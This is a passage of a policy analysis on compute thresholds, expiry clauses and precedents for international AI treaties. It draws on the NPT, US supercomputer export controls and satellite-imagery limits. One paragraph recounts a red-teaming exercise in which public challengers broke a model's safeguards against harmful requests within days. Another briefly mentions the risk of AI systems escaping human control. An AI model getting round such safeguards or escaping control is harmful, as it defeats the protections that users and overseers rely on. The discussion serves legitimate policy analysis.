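The catch-up lag shows followers' progress more directly. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months and 8 index points, slightly more than its earlier figures of three months and about 7 points. For cyber capabilities, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured a shrinking lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

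AISI measured the lag with two tests. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second test was a simulated 32-step network attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

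Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The lag depends on how quickly the leader was improving at the time. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months is at the upper end of AISI's range.

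Prices have fallen even faster than the lag suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance drops between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token, the unit of text companies charge for, fell more than tenfold in the nearly two years to March 2025. AISI found a similar pattern among its cyber tasks. On those that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, based on the developers' advertised prices.

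When a model becomes cheaper to use, the compute that went into training it stays the same, so a threshold in training FLOP does not reflect the change. Lower prices do affect what a restrained state can do with the models it may keep.

### One threshold over three years

These rates can be used to trace how a treaty threshold's coverage changes over time. The numbers below are round, and the largest known training run, Grok 4's, is already about five times the starting point.

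> In this illustration, the leader's largest training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement takes effect, and restrained states may use up to 10²⁵ FLOP. The leader's training compute grows fivefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency triples a year, and everyone has the same methods.

Suppose *T*₀ is the original threshold, *g* and *a* are the factors by which the leader's compute and efficiency grow each year, and *t* is the number of years since the agreement took effect. A fixed threshold stays at *T*₀, but the effective compute it allows rises to *T*₀ × *aᵗ*. A threshold set at one tenth of the leader's run allows *T*₀ × (*g* × *a*)*ᵗ* of effective compute, because the limit rises and the methods improve. To hold effective compute constant, the parties would have to cut the threshold to *T*₀ ÷ *aᵗ*.

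| Years | Leader's largest run | Fixed threshold: effective compute allowed | One tenth of leader: FLOP allowed | One tenth of leader: effective compute allowed | Threshold that holds effective compute constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
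| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 3.4 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

After three years, the fixed threshold allows 27 times as much effective compute as it did at the start, and the threshold at a tenth of the leader allows 3,375 times as much. A state that always trained at the fixed limit would pass the leader's starting level after about 25 months. If the danger began at that level, the treaty would delay it by about two years.

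Under the relative threshold, the restrained state would pass that level after about ten months. From then on it would stay about ten months behind the leader, because effective compute takes about that long to grow tenfold at these rates. Under the fixed threshold, the delay would keep growing. After three years, the restrained state would be about two years and eight months behind, and the leader's largest run would be 1,250 times as large as the restrained state's.

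Holding effective compute constant comes closest to what supporters of an absolute definition want, but it requires the most inspection. By the third year, the threshold is 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the leader's largest run is almost 34,000 times larger. Hundreds of models had already exceeded 10²³ FLOP by 2025, so inspectors would have to monitor a large part of the AI industry.

#### When the agreement also binds the leader

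If the leader promises to stay at 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of its largest run is still 10²⁵ after three years, so the relative threshold no longer rises. Both thresholds then allow the same 27-fold growth in effective compute, and the choice between them hardly matters. If the leader instead slowed to doubling its compute each year, the relative threshold would allow 216-fold growth, which is much closer to the fixed threshold's 27-fold.

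The leader's promise also changes how long a lag a given compute ratio represents. When the leader's compute stops growing, its effective compute rises only threefold a year, so a restrained state with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 25 months behind instead of ten.

By contrast, a twelve-month clause lets a restrained state stay closer to the leader if the leader's training compute is frozen. A state twelve months behind then has a third of the leader's effective compute, compared with a fifteenth under the original assumptions. If the clause is defined by capability, the allowed level also keeps rising during the freeze, because better methods still improve the leader's models each year.

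If drafters also tightened the leader's limit to keep its effective compute constant, the limit would fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. But a threshold for the restrained states defined as a tenth of the largest run *to date* would stay at 10²⁵, because the old run of 10²⁶ would still count. Those states would then have a higher limit than the leader from about the 25th month. Defining the threshold relative to the largest run the agreement currently permits would avoid this.

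#### When efficiency grows at another rate

In the next table, the leader is again free to advance. The starting values and the fivefold growth in its compute stay the same, and only the efficiency rate changes.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute under the fixed threshold after three years | Under one tenth of the leader | Threshold that holds effective compute constant | Time for the fixed threshold to allow the leader's starting level |
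|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 6 times the original | 729 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 47 months |
| 3× | 27 times | 3,375 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 25 months |
| 6× | 216 times | 27,000 times | 4.6 × 10²² | 15 months |
| 16× | 4,096 times | 512,000 times | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 10 months |
| 60× | 216,000 times | 27 million times | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |

Efficiency gains have a proportionally larger effect on the fixed threshold than on the relative one. Going from 1.8-fold to 6-fold gains more than triples the fixed threshold's growth in orders of magnitude, but at most doubles the relative threshold's, because the leader's growing compute already raises it. The choice between the definitions matters less if efficiency grows very quickly, because even a fixed threshold then permits models at the original frontier within a year.

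The constant-capability threshold becomes unworkable at the higher rates. At 16-fold, it falls within three years to roughly the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. At 60-fold, the sixteen chips that the MIRI draft exempts from inspection could reach the threshold in under an hour. If the true rate is anywhere near that, a treaty could not hold capability constant by limiting training compute, and would need controls on research or on the models themselves.

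Growth in training compute also matters, but only for the relative threshold. If the leader's training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent growth in chip sales, a threshold set at a tenth of the leader's compute would allow 422 times the original effective compute after three years, instead of 3,375 times.

### What effective compute misses

The illustration predicts that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute will be about ten months behind. Real open-weight models seem to do better. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute, yet the best open-weight models were only about four months behind in early 2026. Under the formula, a follower with a tenth of the compute could stay that close only if effective compute grew a thousandfold a year, which would require a 200-fold yearly gain in efficiency. That is well above even the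 highest estimates, so followers are probably gaining capability from sources the formula leaves out.

One source is distillation from larger models, whose training compute does not count towards the smaller model's total. If distillation let a restrained state match a model trained with five times as much compute, the 10²⁵ threshold would work like one of 5 × 10²⁵.

Distillation also makes the capabilities allowed under a fixed threshold depend on the frontier, although the threshold is meant to be independent of it. Each time the leader sells access to a better model, restrained states get a better teacher, and the models they can legally train improve even if their own methods do not. The leader could limit this by restricting access, but access to its models is one of the things a restrained state might want in return for signing.

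The other large omission is the compute a model uses when it answers. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. When Epoch AI estimated the compute behind unpublished models from their test scores, it left out reasoning models such as o1 because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

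Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 18 November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A state bound by an agreement could stay under any training threshold and spend heavily on running models instead, and falling prices would make that easier every year.

Running a weaker model more does not always make up for its lower ability. In AISI's simulated attack, a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. But the DeepSeek model got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest model of its time. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan.

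## Whether obligations should expire as capabilities spread

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a state could soon be barred from acquiring a model that its own students run at home. A relative definition mostly avoids this problem, because the twelve-month clause lifts the restriction on each model once the frontier has moved a year past it. Under an absolute definition, a state that promised never to acquire a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would stay bound however many copies were in circulation, unless the agreement specified when the obligation ended.

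Drafters could set a date for an obligation to end, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they gave the 1991 START treaty a term of 15 years. They could also require proof of safety first. Finke reports that the MIRI team wants an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, along with strong controls on misuse and a monitored global project. Drafters could instead lift the limit on a capability once it is widely available. Finke calls any condition that loosens the limits a relaxation condition, and one that ends the agreement for good a termination condition. Wide availability would normally be only a relaxation condition, because the ban on stronger capabilities would stay in place.

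If the drafters include no condition for expiry, general treaty law offers little help. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without an exit clause ends only when every party consents, with narrow exceptions. One exception is a fundamental change of circumstances, which Finke thinks a state might plausibly invoke if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and anyone negotiating about AI in 2026 would foresee that capabilities will spread.

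### Forgoing what anyone can download

If a company abroad publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, criminals and governments outside the agreement can download it. A health ministry in a state bound by the agreement still cannot use the model to sort medical scans without a breach. The obligation then no longer keeps the model from anyone dangerous, and it burdens only those who comply.

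American export law has long addressed this problem. The Export Administration Act of 1979, as amended, barred the government from controlling goods if buyers could get enough of comparable quality abroad, without restriction, to make the controls ineffective. The President could still keep a control by finding that removing it would harm national security. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 likewise left published weights uncontrolled.

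Enforcement also gets harder as a capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but because soil contains traces of uranium, they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Toner thinks AI is in roughly this position, since a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, and was enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

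A rule that nobody can enforce may also weaken the rules around it. A 1995 study for the US Departments of Commerce and Defense examined whether the government could still control exports of moderately powerful computers. According to GAO, Congress's auditing office, the study concluded that controls on computers below a certain speed would cost too much, become steadily less effective and damage the credibility of export controls in general. An AI treaty that banned free software would run the same risk, since officials who ignored the ban every day might take the rest of the treaty less seriously.

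### Two objections

The danger may remain after the capability spreads, as with a model that helps amateurs make pathogens. The claim that a state's restraint "protects no one" also rests on the assumption that the danger comes from having the model, which is truer of individuals than of governments. A hobbyist can run one or a few copies of a downloaded model. A government with 100,000 chips could run an enormous number of copies at once, train them further on secret data and use them to attack a rival's power grid. Its promise not to do so still protects the rival, even though the weights are public.

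The other objection is that a party may be able to cause the spread. Suppose a restrained state secretly trains a forbidden model and then publishes it. Under a simple availability clause, the publication releases every party from the duty, including the one that broke it. A leak would have the same effect, and the government could blame a disgruntled employee. Exempt leaders could publish such models openly, for commercial reasons or to help an ally that had signed as a restrained state. The spread can also happen without bad faith. Several Chinese companies publish strong models as part of their business, and a company that wants customers abroad has no reason to think about the treaty.

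Drafters can try to exclude this kind of spread, but then they need to know where a model came from. If someone posted weights anonymously on a file-sharing site, the parties would be arguing about who developed the model while people were already using it.

### Restriction as a way to buy time

Some researchers accept that capabilities will spread and want governments to use the time before they do to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems exist and how they diffuse becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. The paper calls for more "societal adaptation", meaning reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

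Toner calls the time gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, a government knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Against cyberattacks, she suggests helping the owners of critical infrastructure rework their defences and building the newest models into defensive software before attackers get equivalents. Against biological attacks, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to make vaccines quickly. She presents these as sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

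Governments can lengthen a buffer by delaying when a capability becomes common, for example by keeping the newest models private for a while, and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner thought one such buffer had already begun by early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

Her argument depends on distinguishing *frontier targets* from *fixed-capability targets*. Policies with a frontier target apply to the largest and most expensive systems of the day, which remain few. A fixed-capability target means keeping a particular ability out of circulation even as it gets cheaper every year. Preventing terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability target, so she expects permanent non-proliferation to fail there. She is more hopeful about export controls that limit how many players can build world-class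 clusters, and about using hardware features to verify agreements between the United States and China.

By this reasoning, an absolute limit in a treaty should last as long as defenders need to prepare. Once the capability is everywhere, the limit no longer gives them extra time and can lapse. The parties should check on preparations before then. If hospitals have finished patching, the limit can end early, and if vaccines are still missing, the parties should know while they can still slow the capability's spread. The extra time is also less useful to some states than to others, because the states that the limit restrains may lack both the money to prepare and the frontier models that Toner wants defenders to use.

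Toner acknowledges several weaknesses in her argument. Several new threats could arrive at once, within a few years. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Most importantly, she does not apply the argument to the risk that AI systems escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to bad actors' use of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Her argument therefore does not support letting limits lapse in a treaty written mainly against loss of control, like the MIRI draft.

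One reader who replied to Toner asked why states should not slow AI down if they can coordinate at all, since progress may be exponential but adaptation need not be. Another worried that a world that had let capabilities spread could not go back to restricting them. The second reply is a strong argument against automatic expiry, because published weights cannot be recalled. States that keep a limit too long may lose some benefits for a few years, but they may be unable to restore a limit that lapses too early.

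### Finke's proposal for ending an agreement

The most detailed treatment of exit is *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which Finke presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026. He assumes that the NATO states and China accept a cap on training compute, and that no signatory can remotely switch off another's chips. A great power that broke the agreement would then lose little besides its reputation. He surveyed eight treaties or pairs of treaties to see how they end.

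| Treaty | Term | How a party leaves | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years at least | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea left in 2003; many states do not recognise this |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
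| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody has left |
| Vienna Convention on ozone, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Later treaties replaced it, and the last has expired |
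| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States gave notice, rejoined, and gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Twelve months' notice, but not during an armed conflict | Nobody has left |

None of these treaties contains a test that ends it once the parties have reached their goal. They mostly deal with states that want to leave early. The survey therefore found no precedent for an AI agreement with a proof-of-safety condition.

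Finke then judges possible conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* is whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper or opponents try to block it. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* is whether a state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI. *Precedent* is whether the condition has worked in earlier treaties. He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. A government less convinced of the risk would rank sovereignty higher.

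| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
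| A later body specifies the condition | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

A fixed expiry date is an inaccurate trigger because developers who expect the limits to end can spend the final years preparing to race, and everyone who wants to influence the renewal knows when to lobby. If expiry depends on the number of incidents, an opponent of relaxation could stage some. A lack of incidents with the permitted models also proves little about the forbidden ones. If the limits last until a global AI project exists, any state whose membership is required could block their expiry by refusing to join.

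Progress in preparedness, which includes both safety research and society's ability to absorb shocks, is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but it is also the hardest to write down. A council of experts could decide whether the condition is met, but a government might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council. A technical test could decide instead, but Finke describes a case that shows how hard it is to rely on one. Researchers defended a model against harmful requests and invited people to break its defenses on ten test cases. Over about 3,000 hours, nobody succeeded on all ten. When the researchers later opened a system to a public challenge, several people succeeded on every case within five days. A treaty that accepted the earlier result as proof would have relaxed its limits because of a test that was too small.

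Finke would postpone the decision on when to relax the limits. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation set up at the start would propose conditions for relaxing them. These must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the ozone regime, in which states first promised to do research and agreed on binding cuts only two years later. Because AI moves much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke would instead apply the limits from the first day.

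States could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in a study of 86 agreements. Finke says he would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could catch up, because withdrawals from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty caused so much trouble.

The proposal sensibly allows for how little anyone knows, but letting the agreement expire is the wrong default for anyone worried about the danger. Extending it takes consent, so a government that wants it to end can refuse. The proposal also suggests letting a subset of signatories carry the agreement into its next phase, which would weaken this veto if the United States and China were not both in the subset. Five years is also a long time to keep a compute cap fixed, and the cap might loosen in effect before the new organisation finishes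 its report. If efficiency triples every year, the cap would permit 243 times its original effective compute by the time the parties sat down to discuss relaxing it, and about 2,200 times after the extension.

The grades are one researcher's judgement, and the recommended option has no grade for accuracy, the criterion he considers most important. Wide availability is not among the seven conditions, partly because the agreement limits only training and he expects people to go on using systems at least as powerful as today's. The omission matters more in a treaty that also forbids acquisition. Finke thinks a limit based on dangerous capabilities might need no condition for relaxing it, because it would forbid the risk itself rather than a proxy. That seems too hopeful for cyberattacks, where the same capability becomes less dangerous as defenders patch their systems.

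### The term of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is the obvious precedent for an expiry date. Under the American and Soviet drafts of 1967, the treaty would have lasted indefinitely, and states without nuclear weapons, notably Italy and West Germany, resisted. They did not want to renounce the bomb forever, while five other states kept it, before they had seen whether the nuclear powers would disarm, whether their neighbours would sign and whether inspections would hamper their nuclear industries. Italy proposed a fixed period that would renew automatically for every party that had not given notice.

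Under the compromise in Article X, a conference held twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force would decide by majority whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. Letting it end was not an option, so the date forced a decision without threatening an immediate lapse. The majority's choice would bind the minority.

At the 1995 conference in New York, the nuclear-weapon states and most of their allies wanted to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred renewable fixed periods, which would have let them put pressure on the nuclear powers again. Egypt and other Arab states objected to a permanent treaty while Israel stayed outside it. On 11 May the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. They also adopted disarmament principles, a stronger review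 process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's limited initial term let the restrained states get promises in exchange for renewing it, but only once. When the 2015 review conference broke down over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, the Arab states had no renewal left to withhold. In an AI agreement, several short terms would give restrained states more influence than one long one, though the agreement could collapse at each renewal.

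The spread of nuclear weapons played no formal part in the 1995 decision in New York to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. India, Pakistan and Israel had acquired or were acquiring nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and nobody concluded that the treaty's parties should be free to do the same. That was reasonable while the spread was limited to three countries. If private citizens had been able to copy nuclear weapons, the argument would presumably have been quite different.

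### Computers that outgrew their limits

The best example of limits that changed because a technology became more widely available is the American export control on supercomputers, which measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table combines figures from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, with figures from congressional auditors. The figures from 1996 onward apply to a group of countries that included Russia, China and India.

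| Change | Licence needed above, military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, but unevenly. The 1996 figures stood for three and a half years, and then presidents announced five increases in the next two and a half years. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary office machine was at least three times as fast as the slowest computer that a Russian military laboratory had needed a licence for in 1999.

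Each increase required a decision, and Congress slowed the process. A 1997 law required the President to send Congress a report on the computers available from other countries, their military uses and the effect on national security. Exporters also had to notify the government of sales of computers above a certain speed, and a higher notification level took effect only after a waiting period. The increase announced in August 2000 took effect for notifications 180 days after the President's report, according to the Federal Register (2000). Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard remained, but the law obliged him to keep them.

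International rules lagged further. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, raised its own limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), the United States adopted this change a year later, nearly two years after President Bush had raised the American licensing limit to the same number. In 2006 officials replaced MTOPS with a different unit.

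*Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), the congressional auditors' testimony to a Senate committee, shows that the decisions to relax controls on computer exports depended little on safety. The 1999 presidential report acknowledged that the newly decontrolled computers had important military uses, including aircraft design and anti-submarine sensors, and would have needed controls if they had not been so widely available. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, which a Russian or Chinese military buyer could by then import without a licence.

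The evidence for availability was also weak. Neither the law nor the regulations defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". When the auditors asked for definitions, the Commerce Department defined only "controllability". Officials had based the July 1999 limits on the expected speed of computers with four and eight Intel Pentium processors, which would go on sale a year later. Johnson could confirm that computing power was spreading but couldn't confirm that it had spread far enough to make the controls pointless.

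Most of the supply came from the United States. GAO found in 1999 that the President's report had implied more foreign supply than the evidence supported, since American companies and their partners dominated the market. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the countries concerned. American chipmakers sold processors almost freely, buyers could assemble them into fast computers, and the government then cited those computers as a reason to relax its limits. This was legal and probably unplanned. The same loophole would let an exempt leader's open-weight releases end a treaty's obligations, even if nobody intended to deceive.

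Auditors repeatedly found the paperwork incomplete, including for the last increase in the table. GAO (2002) judged that this increase was based on availability but did not fully meet the law's other requirements. Industry wanted higher limits, and each administration agreed. The duty to give reasons slowed the increases but did not stop them.

### Satellite pictures of Israel

The American limit on satellite images of Israel comes closest to lapsing automatically. The Kyl-Bingaman amendment, which Congress passed in 1996 as part of the defence authorisation act for 1997, lets the government license companies to collect or distribute images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than those available from commercial sources. On paper, the limit loosens as soon as another seller offers sharper images.

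In practice, officials had to decide what was available. They measured image detail by ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image. Zerbini and Fradley report in *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* (2018) that the regulator, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), first accepted a limit of 1 metre in November 1996, on the grounds that Russian film images were about as good. In July 1998 the Departments of State and Commerce overruled NOAA, finding that nobody reliably sold such pictures. The limit became 2 metres and stayed there for 22 years.

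Foreign companies offered images sharper than the 2-metre limit long before the limit changed. Airbus launched the first of its two Pléiades satellites in December 2011, and their images, processed to a resolution of 0.5 metres, eventually covered all of Israel and the Palestinian territories. The South Korean Kompsat-3A, launched in March 2015, offered 0.4 metres. The archaeologists Zerbini and Fradley look for looting pits and other damage to ancient sites, which do not show up at 2 metres. On Google Earth, Jericho appeared blurred while a site in Jordan 35 kilometres away was sharp.

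NOAA had promised in 2006 to review foreign availability at least once a year and publish the results. Zerbini and Fradley found no published reviews, only a brief mention of a 2007 review that changed nothing. In October 2018, NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* kept the limit at 2 metres. The agency accepted that foreign satellites collected sharper images, but said that very few were for sale, that customers had to apply for them, and that the licences often forbade buyers to pass them on.

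Less than two years later it reached the opposite conclusion. *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020), a briefing by an official from the licensing office, describes how staff contacted 16 operators and resellers. Five sold images of Israel sharper than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. The staff obtained 12 sample images and had each analysed twice. The sharpest had a resolution of 0.4 metres. The Federal Register's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) made 0.4 metres the new limit in July 2020.

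The change came about eight years after Pléiades images went on sale and more than five years after the launch of Kompsat-3A. During those years, American operators could not sell images that their foreign rivals could. American resellers needed no licence to sell the foreign images, so a customer in Virginia could buy a sharp French image of Tel Aviv from a local dealer but not a sharp American one. Fradley (2020) recounts in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* that the archaeologists had campaigned for the change. It is not clear how much longer the limit would have lasted if nobody had campaigned against it.

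Officials declared faster computers widely available before the relevant machines were in the shops, but refused to make the same finding about satellite imagery for years after foreign companies had begun to sell it. Politics explains the difference much better than the technical evidence does. A large industry wanted faster computers decontrolled, whereas Israel and its supporters in Congress had asked for the imagery limit, and few people with influence minded it. If an obligation's expiry depends on someone finding that a capability is available, it will expire early or late depending on who wants it to.

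The same office has also used a limit with a fixed end date. Licensing rules from 2020 let the government restrict a capability that no foreign company offered, but for three years at most, as Defense Daily's *NOAA Eliminates Certain Restrictions on Commercial Remote Sensing Companies* explains. In August 2023 NOAA lifted its remaining resolution limits on American satellites, but the Payload article *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*, published that October, noted that imagery of Israel was still limited to 0.4 metres. The three-year rule works much like one of Toner's buffers. It gives the government time to prepare, and it ends without anyone having to prove what foreign companies sell.

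### Writing a lapse into an AI agreement

A treaty clause could borrow from these cases:

> *Illustrative clause, under which a limit lapses once a model is openly available:* A Restrained State may acquire and use any published model whose weights have been available without restriction for twelve months, unless a Party published them or the Parties decide by majority to keep the limit.

"Without restriction" serves the same purpose as NOAA's reasoning in 2018. Open weights meet this condition, but a model that customers can reach only through a company's website, under terms the company may change, does not, because a restrained state could lose access to it overnight. Twelve months gives the parties time to examine the model and prepare for its misuse, and puts the burden of acting on those who want to keep the limit. To avoid vague findings like those made under the computer controls,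 the treaty could require a majority that wants to keep the limit to publish its reasons, including who could still be harmed by a state's use of a model that private citizens already have.

The clause lifts restrictions only on the published model. A restrained state could run that model but could not train an equivalent, which matters because a state that can train an equivalent has most of what it needs to train a better one. Further training of the published model would need a separate limit, as in the MIRI draft.

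The exception for models published by a party prevents a state from ending its own obligations by releasing a model. It follows the satellite rule, under which only non-American sources counted. But almost every company able to publish a strong model is in the United States or China. If both states joined, hardly any release would trigger the lapse, and restrained states would again be forgoing software that anyone could download. Drafters could instead ignore only releases that breached the agreement. A restrained state could then no longer benefit from its own violation, but a lawful release by an exempt leader would free everyone, so that leader could still decide when the others' obligations ended.

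## What each definition leaves the restrained states with

A state that promises to forgo a technology bears the burden of that promise every year. It keeps the right to build whatever the agreement allows, and it usually receives something in return. An exchange that looks fair when signed can become unfair if the permitted models fall further behind the frontier or the promised help goes out of date. Non-nuclear states have been judging a bargain of this kind since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970.

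### What the non-nuclear states got

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons were promised, in return, help with peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV and negotiations towards disarmament under Article VI.

Non-nuclear parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have received real help with peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs projects in cancer treatment, plant breeding and water management across the developing world, and Japan and South Korea built large nuclear power industries as non-nuclear parties. The complaints are mostly about who decides how much a state may have. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, has told successive review conferences that suppliers' export controls hold back peaceful nuclear trade. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group also allowed its members to trade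 with India, which had the bomb and had never signed the treaty, giving it much of the benefit promised to states that had joined and kept their commitments.

In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and in 2010 the parties agreed on a 64-point action plan. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But nobody set a date for reaching zero. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Frustration with Article VI led 122 states to vote for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, less than three months before the next review conference was due to open.

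Neither article contains an amount or a deadline, so a state that thinks it has received too little under "the fullest possible exchange" cannot point to a specific requirement that the other side has failed to meet.

Article V was more specific but did worse. It said nuclear powers would provide non-nuclear states with the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as excavation, at prices that excluded research costs. The offer became worthless when governments lost interest in digging with nuclear explosives. Drafters who promise access to one particular AI model could make the same mistake.

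A major advantage of the nuclear bargain for restrained states is that advances in weapons don't make civilian nuclear technology less useful. A power station in South Korea, for example, works just as well after the United States builds a better warhead. In AI, the forbidden systems and the useful ones are the same kind of software, so the leader's progress changes what restrained states are missing.

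### A gap of ten or a gap of 1,250

In the earlier illustration, an exempt leader starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and restrained states start with a limit of 10²⁵. Under the relative threshold, the leader's largest run is always ten times the largest that a restrained state may attempt. Under the fixed threshold, the ratio is 10 × 5ᵗ after *t* years, or 1,250 after three years.

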